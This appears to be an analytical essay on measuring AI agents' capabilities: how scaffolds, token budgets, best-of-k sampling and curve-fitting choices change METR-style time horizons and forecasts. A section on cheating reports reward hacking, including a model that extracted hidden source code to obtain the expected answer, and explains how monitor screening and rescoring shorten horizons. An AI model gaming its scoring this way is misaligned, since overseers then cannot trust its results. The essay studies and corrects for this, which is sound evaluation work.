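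Some pairings of model and scaffold showed larger effects. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, although the gap was under two points on the larger set. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended that way, and all but one failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, an increase just short of statistical significance.

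The largest differences come from Starace's study, which used GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace compared ReAct with a scaffold that splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and with one that has the model write a full plan before acting. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions in ReAct and 84% in its best scaffold.

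Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5 (the weakest), 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so there was no sign that better models make elicitation unnecessary.

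The 28-point gap probably overstates how much a scaffold's structure helps. The ReAct agent had a different web tool from the others and no text editor. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools and gave Opus similar advantages over ReAct, so the tools may account for much of the gap. Starace also excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, nearly all of them in the structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may have made a scaffold that forces them to plan unusually helpful.

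### How success grows with the token budget

A model that could solve a problem in two hours of work will fail if the evaluator stops it after one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how often this happens. They gave six models much larger computing budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Their scaffold summarised earlier work when the history grew too long, and agents could submit many answers.

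| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
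| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous, and the tested budgets are less than twice as large. On HealthBench, by contrast, increasing the token budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

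These gains also depend on generous rules. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, which gives some of the same benefit as repeated attempts. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. The gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give such feedback, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use.

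To judge whether a budget is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how fast the score was still rising at the limit:

growth per tenfold increase in budget = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

A growth rate below one point per tenfold increase in tokens counted as a plateau. Suppose an agent scores 57% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 10 million. Dividing the three-point gain by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives a growth rate of about ten points per tenfold increase, so the budget is still limiting the agent's score. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models that the institute had tested on cybersecurity contests were still improving at 50 million.

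Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who keeps the same budget from year to year may therefore underestimate new models by more than old ones, which would make progress look slower than it is.

However, more spending does not always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity competition tasks, rose with spending, but success on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security investigations, did not reliably rise. Agents on BOTS v1 often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the key piece of evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on BOTS v1 at a lower cost than some worse scores.

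### Forecasts under low and high elicitation

If elicitation gaps were stable, an evaluator could measure the gap once and apply it to later models. Forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made in February 2025 now provide a test of whether the gaps are stable. They used release dates to project models' general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and then converted the projected ratings into benchmark scores.

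The low-elicitation forecast used the forecasters' own runs of 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. Each run stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, which can be compared with the forecasts for January 2026.

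| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score at end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | None | 1.13, on five of seven tasks |

The high forecast was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench. A fair check of the low forecast needs results from a simple scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, each solved 76.4% of tasks with that scaffold, so the low forecast was about 22 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between simple and best elicitation, but the gap in these results was about five.

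Progress remained faster than the low forecast, in which models with simple scaffolds would reach 90% in January 2028. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with only a command line.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method didn't account for the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Early scaffolds prompted models to find the bug, write a test and try again. Developers have probably since trained much of that behaviour into the models, so scaffolds have less to add. The comparison isn't exact, since mini-SWE-agent differs from Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold and developers also work hard to raise scores on this benchmark. But it would clearly be a mistake to raise a 2026 score by the 29 points that separated the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet results.

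### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure gains from different starting points. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compared Codex with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a terminal, and GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in Codex. METR found no gain for the same model when it compared Codex with Triframe, a scaffold that already proposes and compares several actions. Even if the tasks had been the same, both results could hold, because Codex can be much better than a bare terminal without being better than Triframe.

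The gain also varies by model. CAIS found a gap of four points for GPT-5.4, 12 for its smaller "mini" version and 15 for the even smaller "nano". Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, more than the 53.4% Anthropic reported. A model can depend on the scaffold it learned to use. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one scaffold's transcripts lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another.

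Differences in budget can be mistaken for differences in scaffold design. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 76.4% with Codex. Mini-SWE-agent also cost more, at $1.36 per task against $0.65 for Codex, so the extra spending may explain its higher score.

The largest gaps in scores often occur because something was broken. In one study that Liu and Han describe, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Chance also widens the reported gaps. Scores from ten runs of an unchanged setup can differ by up to six points, and the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow as more scaffolds are compared.

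Elicitation changes the result most when the original setup lacks a necessary tool, stops the model before its score levels off, or suits an older model better than the one being tested. It matters much less when the model already has a capable general scaffold and enough computing budget, and evaluators have fixed the obvious failures. METR's horizon estimates for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 seem to fit the second case.

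These differences in score can be translated into horizons with the success curve, as long as the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and its slope resembles that of METR's suite:

change in horizon = 2^(change in log-odds ÷ slope per doubling)

At the typical slope of 0.6, raising success from 50% to 55% lengthens the horizon by about a quarter. Raising it from 33% to 62.2%, as the better scaffold did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would make the horizon about four times as long. A modest scaffold effect is smaller than the uncertainty in most published horizons, but poor elicitation can make a model look more than half a year less advanced than it is.

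### Signs of under-elicitation

An evaluator can often find these problems in the transcripts and the record of token use:

- The agent makes malformed tool calls, or tries to use tools that do not exist. METR counts simple formatting errors as spurious, and expects a new model to be no worse at such basics than its predecessors.
- The agent stops early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), one agent ignored a warning that it was seeing only part of a file. It answered 49 items out of millions and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unspent.
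- Failed runs tend to exhaust the budget. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed.
- The score is still rising at the largest budget tested.
- The agent fails tasks that should be easy, or its results swing widely between attempts at the same task. METR gives the example of scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale.

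None of these signs proves that the model could have done better. An agent with no idea how to solve a task may also work until its budget runs out. When *Agent in a Bottle* removed the cut-off at 5 million tokens, some agents improved substantially and others did not. Liu and Han saw 11 of 45 runs of Qwen3.8-27B overflow the context window in mini-SWE-agent, which does not shorten the history. The model also failed most of those tasks with the other two scaffolds, which do shorten it.

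Evaluators can test the effect of a suspected problem by fixing it and rerunning the tasks. They also need to rerun the unchanged setup to see how much the score varies by chance. This comparison requires many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a difference of five points about 80% of the time.

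## Crediting an elicitation boost without counting it twice

When an evaluator repairs a setup and reruns the tasks, the improvement shows up as a higher success rate, say 58%, up from 50%. But the conversion to an effective horizon needs a multiplier, the elicitation boost E.

### From a higher success rate to a longer horizon

The formula for turning a scaffold's gain into a longer horizon follows from the success curve. On tasks of length t, a system with horizon h succeeds with log-odds of β(log h − log t). Better elicitation doesn't change the tasks, so t stays the same and the log-odds rise to β(log h′ − log t), where h′ is the new horizon. Subtracting the first expression from the second removes t:

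β(log h′ − log h) = log(new odds) − log(old odds)

so

h′ ÷ h = (new odds ÷ old odds)^(1/β)

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate means odds of 1, 58% means 1.38 and 60% means 1.5. At the typical slope of 0.87 in natural-log units:

- Going from 50% to 58% multiplies the horizon by 1.38^(1/0.87), or about 1.45.
- Going from 50% to 60% multiplies it by 1.5^(1/0.87), or about 1.6.

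If horizons double every four months, these gains equal a little over two months of progress and a little under three, respectively. The effect on the horizon depends heavily on the starting point. A ten-point gain from 85% to 95% would multiply the horizon by four.

### When a fixed slope is a bad assumption

Holding β fixed assumes that better elicitation raises the log-odds equally on tasks of every length, but many fixes don't. Suppose a formatting bug spoils one run in ten, regardless of the task. Fixing it raises the log-odds most on short tasks, where the bug causes nearly all the failures, so the curve gets steeper. A larger token budget mainly helps on long tasks and makes the curve flatter. In either case the 50% and 80% horizons change by different factors, so an evaluator with enough tasks should refit the curve instead of using the formula.

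The slope may also be wrong. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the horizon by 2.0 if the slope is 0.4 per doubling, but by only 1.26 if it is 1.2. Errors in the human times flatten the fitted slope and so make every boost look bigger than it is. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study based on workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, tests for this flattening. It also treats capability gains as a uniform shift in log-odds, as the formula here does, but checks the result by fitting a separate slope for each quarter.

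Barry's finding in favour of one shared slope held up on 11 of the 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, but it doesn't show that a new scaffold leaves the slope unchanged. Even a correct slope gives the wrong multiplier for horizons between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve is nearly flat.

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so averaging over them produces a flatter curve than the one for a typical task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes work by Moss that separates the two curves. The slope of 0.87 is for the average curve, so applying it to a gain measured on repeated runs of one task exaggerates the boost.

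The logistic shape is a further assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's curve with a simpler rule in which success decays exponentially with task length. Under exponential decay, raising success from 50% to 60% would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.36 instead of 1.6.

### The trend already includes past elicitation

Because METR tunes its setup for each model, every point on the horizon trend includes some elicitation, and as scaffolds and budgets improved, the improvement went into the slope of the trend. In November 2025, for example, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used until then. (Part of the reason was an interface that made the scaffold use more tokens per action, and the gain beyond 5 million tokens was modest.)

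An analyst with good evidence of under-elicitation can raise today's level. Adding future improvements in elicitation on top of the trend counts them twice.

Suppose the best measured horizon was 1.25 hours a year ago and is ten hours now, a doubling every four months. Tests show that a better setup would lengthen today's horizon by a factor of 1.5. The adjusted level is 15 hours, and three more doublings give 120 hours in a year's time. Counting the boost twice gives 180 hours, and there are two easy ways to make this mistake. One is to raise only the latest point to 15 hours and redraw the line, which turns an eightfold annual increase into a twelvefold one. The other is to keep the original slope but multiply by 1.5 again to allow for better scaffolds over the coming year. Scaffolds will probably improve, but they also improved during the year that produced the slope, so the slope already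 includes the effect of such improvements.

An extra allowance for growth makes sense if the trend comes from a fixed scaffold, as in the low-elicitation forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, or if elicitation is about to improve faster than it used to. In the second case, the allowance should cover only the improvement beyond the old rate.

The boost can also be less than one. In preliminary tests on a somewhat different set of tasks, METR estimated a horizon below one hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold.

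### Best-of-k sampling

Best-of-k sampling, often written pass@k, gives a model k separate attempts at a task and keeps the one that scores best. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If five attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, and the conversion formula would make the horizon more than 50 times as long. The gain is much smaller in practice because whatever makes a task hard for a model affects every attempt. GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks of around two hours and had mixed results on only another third. If each attempt at a mixed task has an even chance, five attempts raise the overall success rate from 50% to 66%, which roughly doubles the horizon.

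RE-Bench shows how well the technique can work with a good scorer. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the best AI result at the end of 2024 came from an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made 128 half-hour attempts at each task, starting afresh each time, and the scoring program picked the best. Its average score was 0.61, for an estimated $1,300. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, for about $1,500. So 64 hours of agent attempts nearly matched eight hours of human work, for slightly less money. People also benefit from repeated attempts. The best of eight human attempts averaged 1.27, for about $10,000.

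The sampling's contribution to the AI score is less certain. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supplied the timeline for the AI 2027 scenario, Jurkovic estimated that best-of-k was worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench. At that forecast's doubling time of 4.5 months, this would lengthen a horizon by a factor of about 1.9 to 3.4. Lifland's range for losing both best-of-k and intermediate feedback was one to 18 months, and both figures are guesses. They also left out a RE-Bench task that a model could pass by luck, because a lucky pass would have been almost certain in 128 attempts.

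Best-of-k is fair on RE-Bench because the human participants could also check their scores as they worked. But in a comparison included in Lifland and Jurkovic's report, human experts called the scoring function only 3.4 times an hour, while agents called it 25 to 37 times. A horizon based on such scores therefore depends on feedback being easy to get, which it isn't in many real projects.

The survey behind *AI 2025 Forecasts* accepted only single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, because an engineer fixing the bug in real life wouldn't have the hidden tests that decide whether a fix counts. Binksmith and colleagues therefore excluded a score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3, which they described as the best of five attempts.

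Without a scorer, someone has to pick the right answer out from the wrong ones, and the usual substitutes are to take the most common answer or have another model rate the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that these methods do not always improve as the number of attempts grows. Some correct solutions appeared in 1% of samples or fewer, and a majority vote will discard those.

Imperfect tests impose a limit of their own, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed. Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction p of attempts, the tests pass every correct solution, and they also pass a fraction f of wrong ones. If the user accepts the first solution that passes, the chance that it is correct is

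p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

With p at 1% and f at 5%, this comes to 17%. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten. They also found that weaker models had higher false-positive rates on two coding benchmarks, so resampling a weak model could not always match one attempt by a strong one.

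A best-of-k gain belongs in E only if the real work comes with a scorer about as good as the benchmark's and a budget for the attempts. METR's "composite" agent shows how much selecting results after the fact can raise a horizon. For each task, METR took the result of whichever agent had done best on it. The composite's horizon was about ten hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR doubted that anyone could build an agent nearly as capable as the composite with one attempt per task.

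### The AI 2025 survey's two rules

The survey set two conditions for counting an AI result on RE-Bench, which Lifland and Jurkovic adopted for their forecast. Any tools, scaffolds or sampling methods were allowed as long as:

- The AI had no unfair and systematic advantage over the human participants. Internet access that people lacked would break this rule, and so would automatic grading of several answers when people got no such grading.
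- The AI used no more computing power than a human's wages for the same task, done to the same level, would buy. The survey called this human cost parity.

The second rule is harder to apply when a model solves only part of a benchmark. The survey's method ranks the questions by human cost. If the AI solves N% of them, the budget is the total human cost of the cheapest N%, plus the cost of the most expensive question in that group for every question left unsolved. Suppose ten questions cost people $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000. An AI that solves six gets $2,100 for the cheapest six and 4 × $600 for the other four, or $4,500 in total. This stops the AI from spending large sums on questions that nobody would reasonably pay that much to have answered.

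Lifland and Jurkovic applied the same limit to horizons, counting a task only if the AI finished it at least as fast and as cheaply as a person. This made no difference in early 2025, because METR's runs cost far less than human labour. The forecasters estimated from one of METR's charts that the agents were about 30 times cheaper on the median task and perhaps five to ten times cheaper on average. An agent could therefore make many extra attempts within the cost limit, though this matters only if the extra attempts help.

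### How far extra spending helps

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human produce the same improvement on an optimisation problem. The agent produces more improvement than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon is calculated by plotting each one's progress against spending and finding where the two curves cross.

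METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together cut 9.8% from the training time, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' own. This gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1% improvement. METR priced the work at $150 an hour and rounded the result to $2,500 per 1% improvement.

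Six models then worked alone from the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every solution that appeared to set a new best. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had a speedup of about 1%.

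These values depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The results may be too low. Experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' costs, and METR considered its setup wasteful. The starting record also contained some AI-generated improvements, which left less for the agents to find. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Much of the rest came from tuning too closely to the contest's exact target. The models are also no longer current, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

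For elicitation, the shape of the agents' curves matters more than the dollar figures. Agents tended to find the easy improvements early and then slow down, so running an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget twice won't double the gain. Cost parity sets the most an evaluator can reasonably spend, and the performance curve shows whether the last part of that spending improves performance. If agents come to stay ahead at every budget, the measure will be undefined because the curves won't cross.

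An expenditure horizon is also a poor substitute for a task horizon. Dividing $3,300 by $150 an hour gives 22 hours, but the agent spent most of its money on graphics processors. The score was a continuous speedup with no threshold for success, so the 22-hour figure doesn't measure success on 22-hour tasks.

### Successes that came from cheating

Some corrections shorten the horizon, such as those for reward hacking, which is when an agent exploits a fault in the scoring program or uses a method that the task forbids. The run looks like a success although the agent didn't do the work.

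METR screened 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs with a GPT-5-based monitor. It flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Marking those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures cut the 50% horizon by 28%, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The top of the confidence interval fell from ten hours to six.

METR also looked for errors that had lowered the score and found seven faulty or ambiguous tasks. Excluding them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this check highly biased because it had reviewed only failed runs, and correcting errors in those can only raise the score. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models changed little.

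Rescoring mattered far more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
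| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks with no data, so it isn't a neutral compromise. Counting them as failures is the safest choice for a conversion, though it may understate the model's ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. METR suspects that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. If so, better instructions could recover some of the lost horizon, which would be a legitimate elicitation boost. METR's published horizons normally include the rescoring, so they need no second discount for cheating.

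### The lead of unreleased models

Developers have models that they haven't released yet, and these may be better than anything outsiders can test. That is a separate matter from elicitation, which gets more out of the same model. The lead is a length of time, and the trend's doubling time turns it into a multiplier:

internal horizon = public horizon × 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Lifland and Jurkovic estimate the lead at 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. With a four-month doubling time, the central estimate multiplies the horizon by 1.23 and the upper end by 2.8. METR assumed 60 days, a factor of 1.4, when it projected how capable OpenAI's models might become after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

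The factor belongs in an estimate of what a developer can do privately, or of when a milestone will first occur inside a company, but not in a business's decision about what to delegate to a model it can buy. Kinniment and colleagues limited their November 2026 update to public models, so their results don't already include the lead.

Public models can also give a misleading rate of progress. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone would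 still fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

METR's estimate used Anthropic's own benchmark index, so it doesn't translate directly into a doubling time for horizons. But if that doubling time fell from four months to two, a 60-day lead would correspond to a horizon 2 times as long, instead of 1.4 times.

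## Moving from a 50 percent to an 80 or 99 percent horizon

To get the horizon at a success rate above 50%, divide the 50% horizon by R, the ratio between the two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, so R was about four. Horizons were then doubling every seven months. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) calculated that if the ratio held for other models, going from 50% to 80% success at a given task length would take two doublings, or 14 months.

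### How much the ratio varies between models

On a logistic curve, R depends only on the slope. *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a November 2026 paper by Ruiqi Zhao, lists fitted slopes for ten leading models on version 1.1 of METR's tasks. Nine of them imply these ratios:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 20 minutes | 4.9 |
| o3 | 3.1 hours | 41 minutes | 4.6 |
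| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 55 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 42 minutes | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 52 minutes | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.6 hours | 68 minutes | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 63 minutes | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 68 minutes | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 129 minutes | 8.0 |

Zhao's fitting procedure differs from METR's, so the 50% horizons don't quite match the published ones. Taken at face value, Zhao's estimates give Claude Opus 4.6 twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but the same 80% horizon. They also give Gemini 3 Pro a shorter 50% horizon than GPT-5 but a longer 80% horizon.

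Some of this variation is probably an artefact. The three largest ratios belong to the three models with the longest horizons, which the task suite constrains least. A curve that is too flat makes their 50% horizons too long and their 80% horizons too short, and both errors increase the ratio.

The evidence for this comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, March 2026). Barry corrected Opus 4.6's horizons for noise in the task lengths under each of four curves, once with all the tasks and once with only the private ones. The eight resulting ratios all lie between 4.4 and 6.0, well below the 9.8 in the table.

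The ratio between a model's 50 and 80 percent horizons can depend more on how the curve is fitted and which tasks are included than on the model. METR's published horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 on version 1.0 have a ratio of nearly 11, but Zhao's slope for the same model and version implies 4.0. METR's figure still included the mistaken penalty that flattened its curves, and Zhao used only tasks with at least two runs. Unless a model has many results on tasks both shorter and longer than its horizons, a ratio of about five is a better guess than the model's own fitted ratio.

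### Two curves beyond 80 percent

Version 1.1 has enough tasks for a rough estimate of the 80% horizon, but estimates of the 90% or 99% horizon depend mostly on which curve the analyst assumes. The main simple alternative to the logistic curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail.

Suppose an agent has the same small chance λ of fatally going wrong in each minute of work, where the minutes are those that a person would need. The chance of getting through t minutes is (1 − λ)^t, which for small λ is very close to e^(−λt). The 50% horizon h is the length at which this equals one half, so λ = ln 2 ÷ h. The length at which it equals p is −ln p ÷ λ. Dividing the first length by the second gives

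R = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

Under this rule, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the horizon at a given success rate doesn't depend on the slope, so it is the same for every model. The 50% horizon is 0.693 ÷ 0.223 = 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. As a check, three consecutive pieces of work that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time.

Here are the two rules side by side, with the logistic at its typical slope of 0.6 per doubling:

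| Required success rate | R, logistic | R, constant hazard | What remains of a two-hour 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.1 | 24 or 39 minutes |
| 90% | 13 | 6.6 | 9 or 18 minutes |
| 95% | 30 | 14 | 4 or 9 minutes |
| 99% | 200 | 69 | 36 seconds or 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2,900 | 690 | 2 or 10 seconds |

At high success rates, requiring a failure rate one-tenth as high divides the horizon by ten under a constant-hazard model and by about 14 under a logistic model. The two models' horizons differ by a factor of 1.6 at 80% success and about three at 99%.

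### Ord's half-life argument

Ord proposed the constant-hazard rule. The hazard rate is an agent's chance of failing in the next minute, given that it hasn't failed so far. If this rate is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If the subtasks are independent and carry the same risk of failure per minute, the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length, however finely one divides the task. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work in a row: if it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both. It would also suggest that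 agents are bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

Ord argued for the exponential because it fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic, with one parameter instead of two. He compared the fits by eye and called for a formal test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the exponential predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the measured 15 minutes.

People did not fit a constant hazard. In METR's data they succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, which would imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may be better than AI agents at catching errors. Ord also offered another explanation, which later became important. Mixing people of different abilities produces a curve that flattens out even if each person's hazard is constant.

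### Hamilton's Weibull fit

Hamilton (2026) ran the formal comparison in January, using a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

p = exp(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later minute. The corresponding ratio is

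R = (ln 0.5 ÷ ln p)^(1/k)

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model tested and roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, it was about 0.37. More capable models had a lower overall hazard but no consistent difference in k. The two quantities are correlated and were estimated from limited data, and Hamilton warned against reading much into the lack of a trend in k.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been persuasive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

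METR's logistic fitted the data about as well as the Weibull, though. Each fitted better for seven models, and Hamilton's combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves are almost indistinguishable between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information is, but diverge widely outside that range. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. The gap depends heavily on k. With k at 0.9, R at 99% success is about 110, less than the logistic's 200, but with k at 0.6 it is nearly 1,200. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

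### Why the horizon curve cannot reveal the hazard

Zhao's paper shows that a Weibull fit can't establish that the hazard falls during a task, because every horizon curve averages over many different tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Even though the hazard is constant within each task, average success falls from 100% to 74% over the first ten minutes of task length, but only from 47% to 44% between one hour and two. The curve flattens because nearly all the successes at those longer lengths are on easy tasks.

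Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less, in natural-log units, could come from such a mixture of constant hazards or from tasks whose hazards all rise. Nearly all the models in the table have slopes in this range, which corresponds to a 50-to-80 ratio of at least four. Within the family of models that Zhao considers, the curve only sets a minimum for k. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied the difficulty. Fitting a Weibull curve to the results gave a k of 0.53, in the range that Hamilton and Ord had taken as a sign of falling hazard.

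Running each task twice can show whether its hazard is constant. If it is, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run would survive a task twice as long. This holds for any λ, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks. The curve for two successes should then be the single-run curve shifted toward shorter tasks by one doubling of length. A larger shift points to a falling hazard, and a smaller shift to a rising one.

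Zhao applied this test to the public records of individual runs on METR's two suites, about 41,600 runs on version 1.0 and 24,000 on version 1.1. Runs launched together might share a fault, which would make their outcomes agree too often and the shift look too small. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches, defined by gaps of at least an hour between start times. For the five leading models on version 1.0, the estimated shifts were between 0.24 and 0.43 doublings, and every confidence interval was below one. On version 1.1, three of the five models that allowed the comparison had intervals below one. A falling hazard would produce an interval entirely above one, but none of the main analyses found such an interval.

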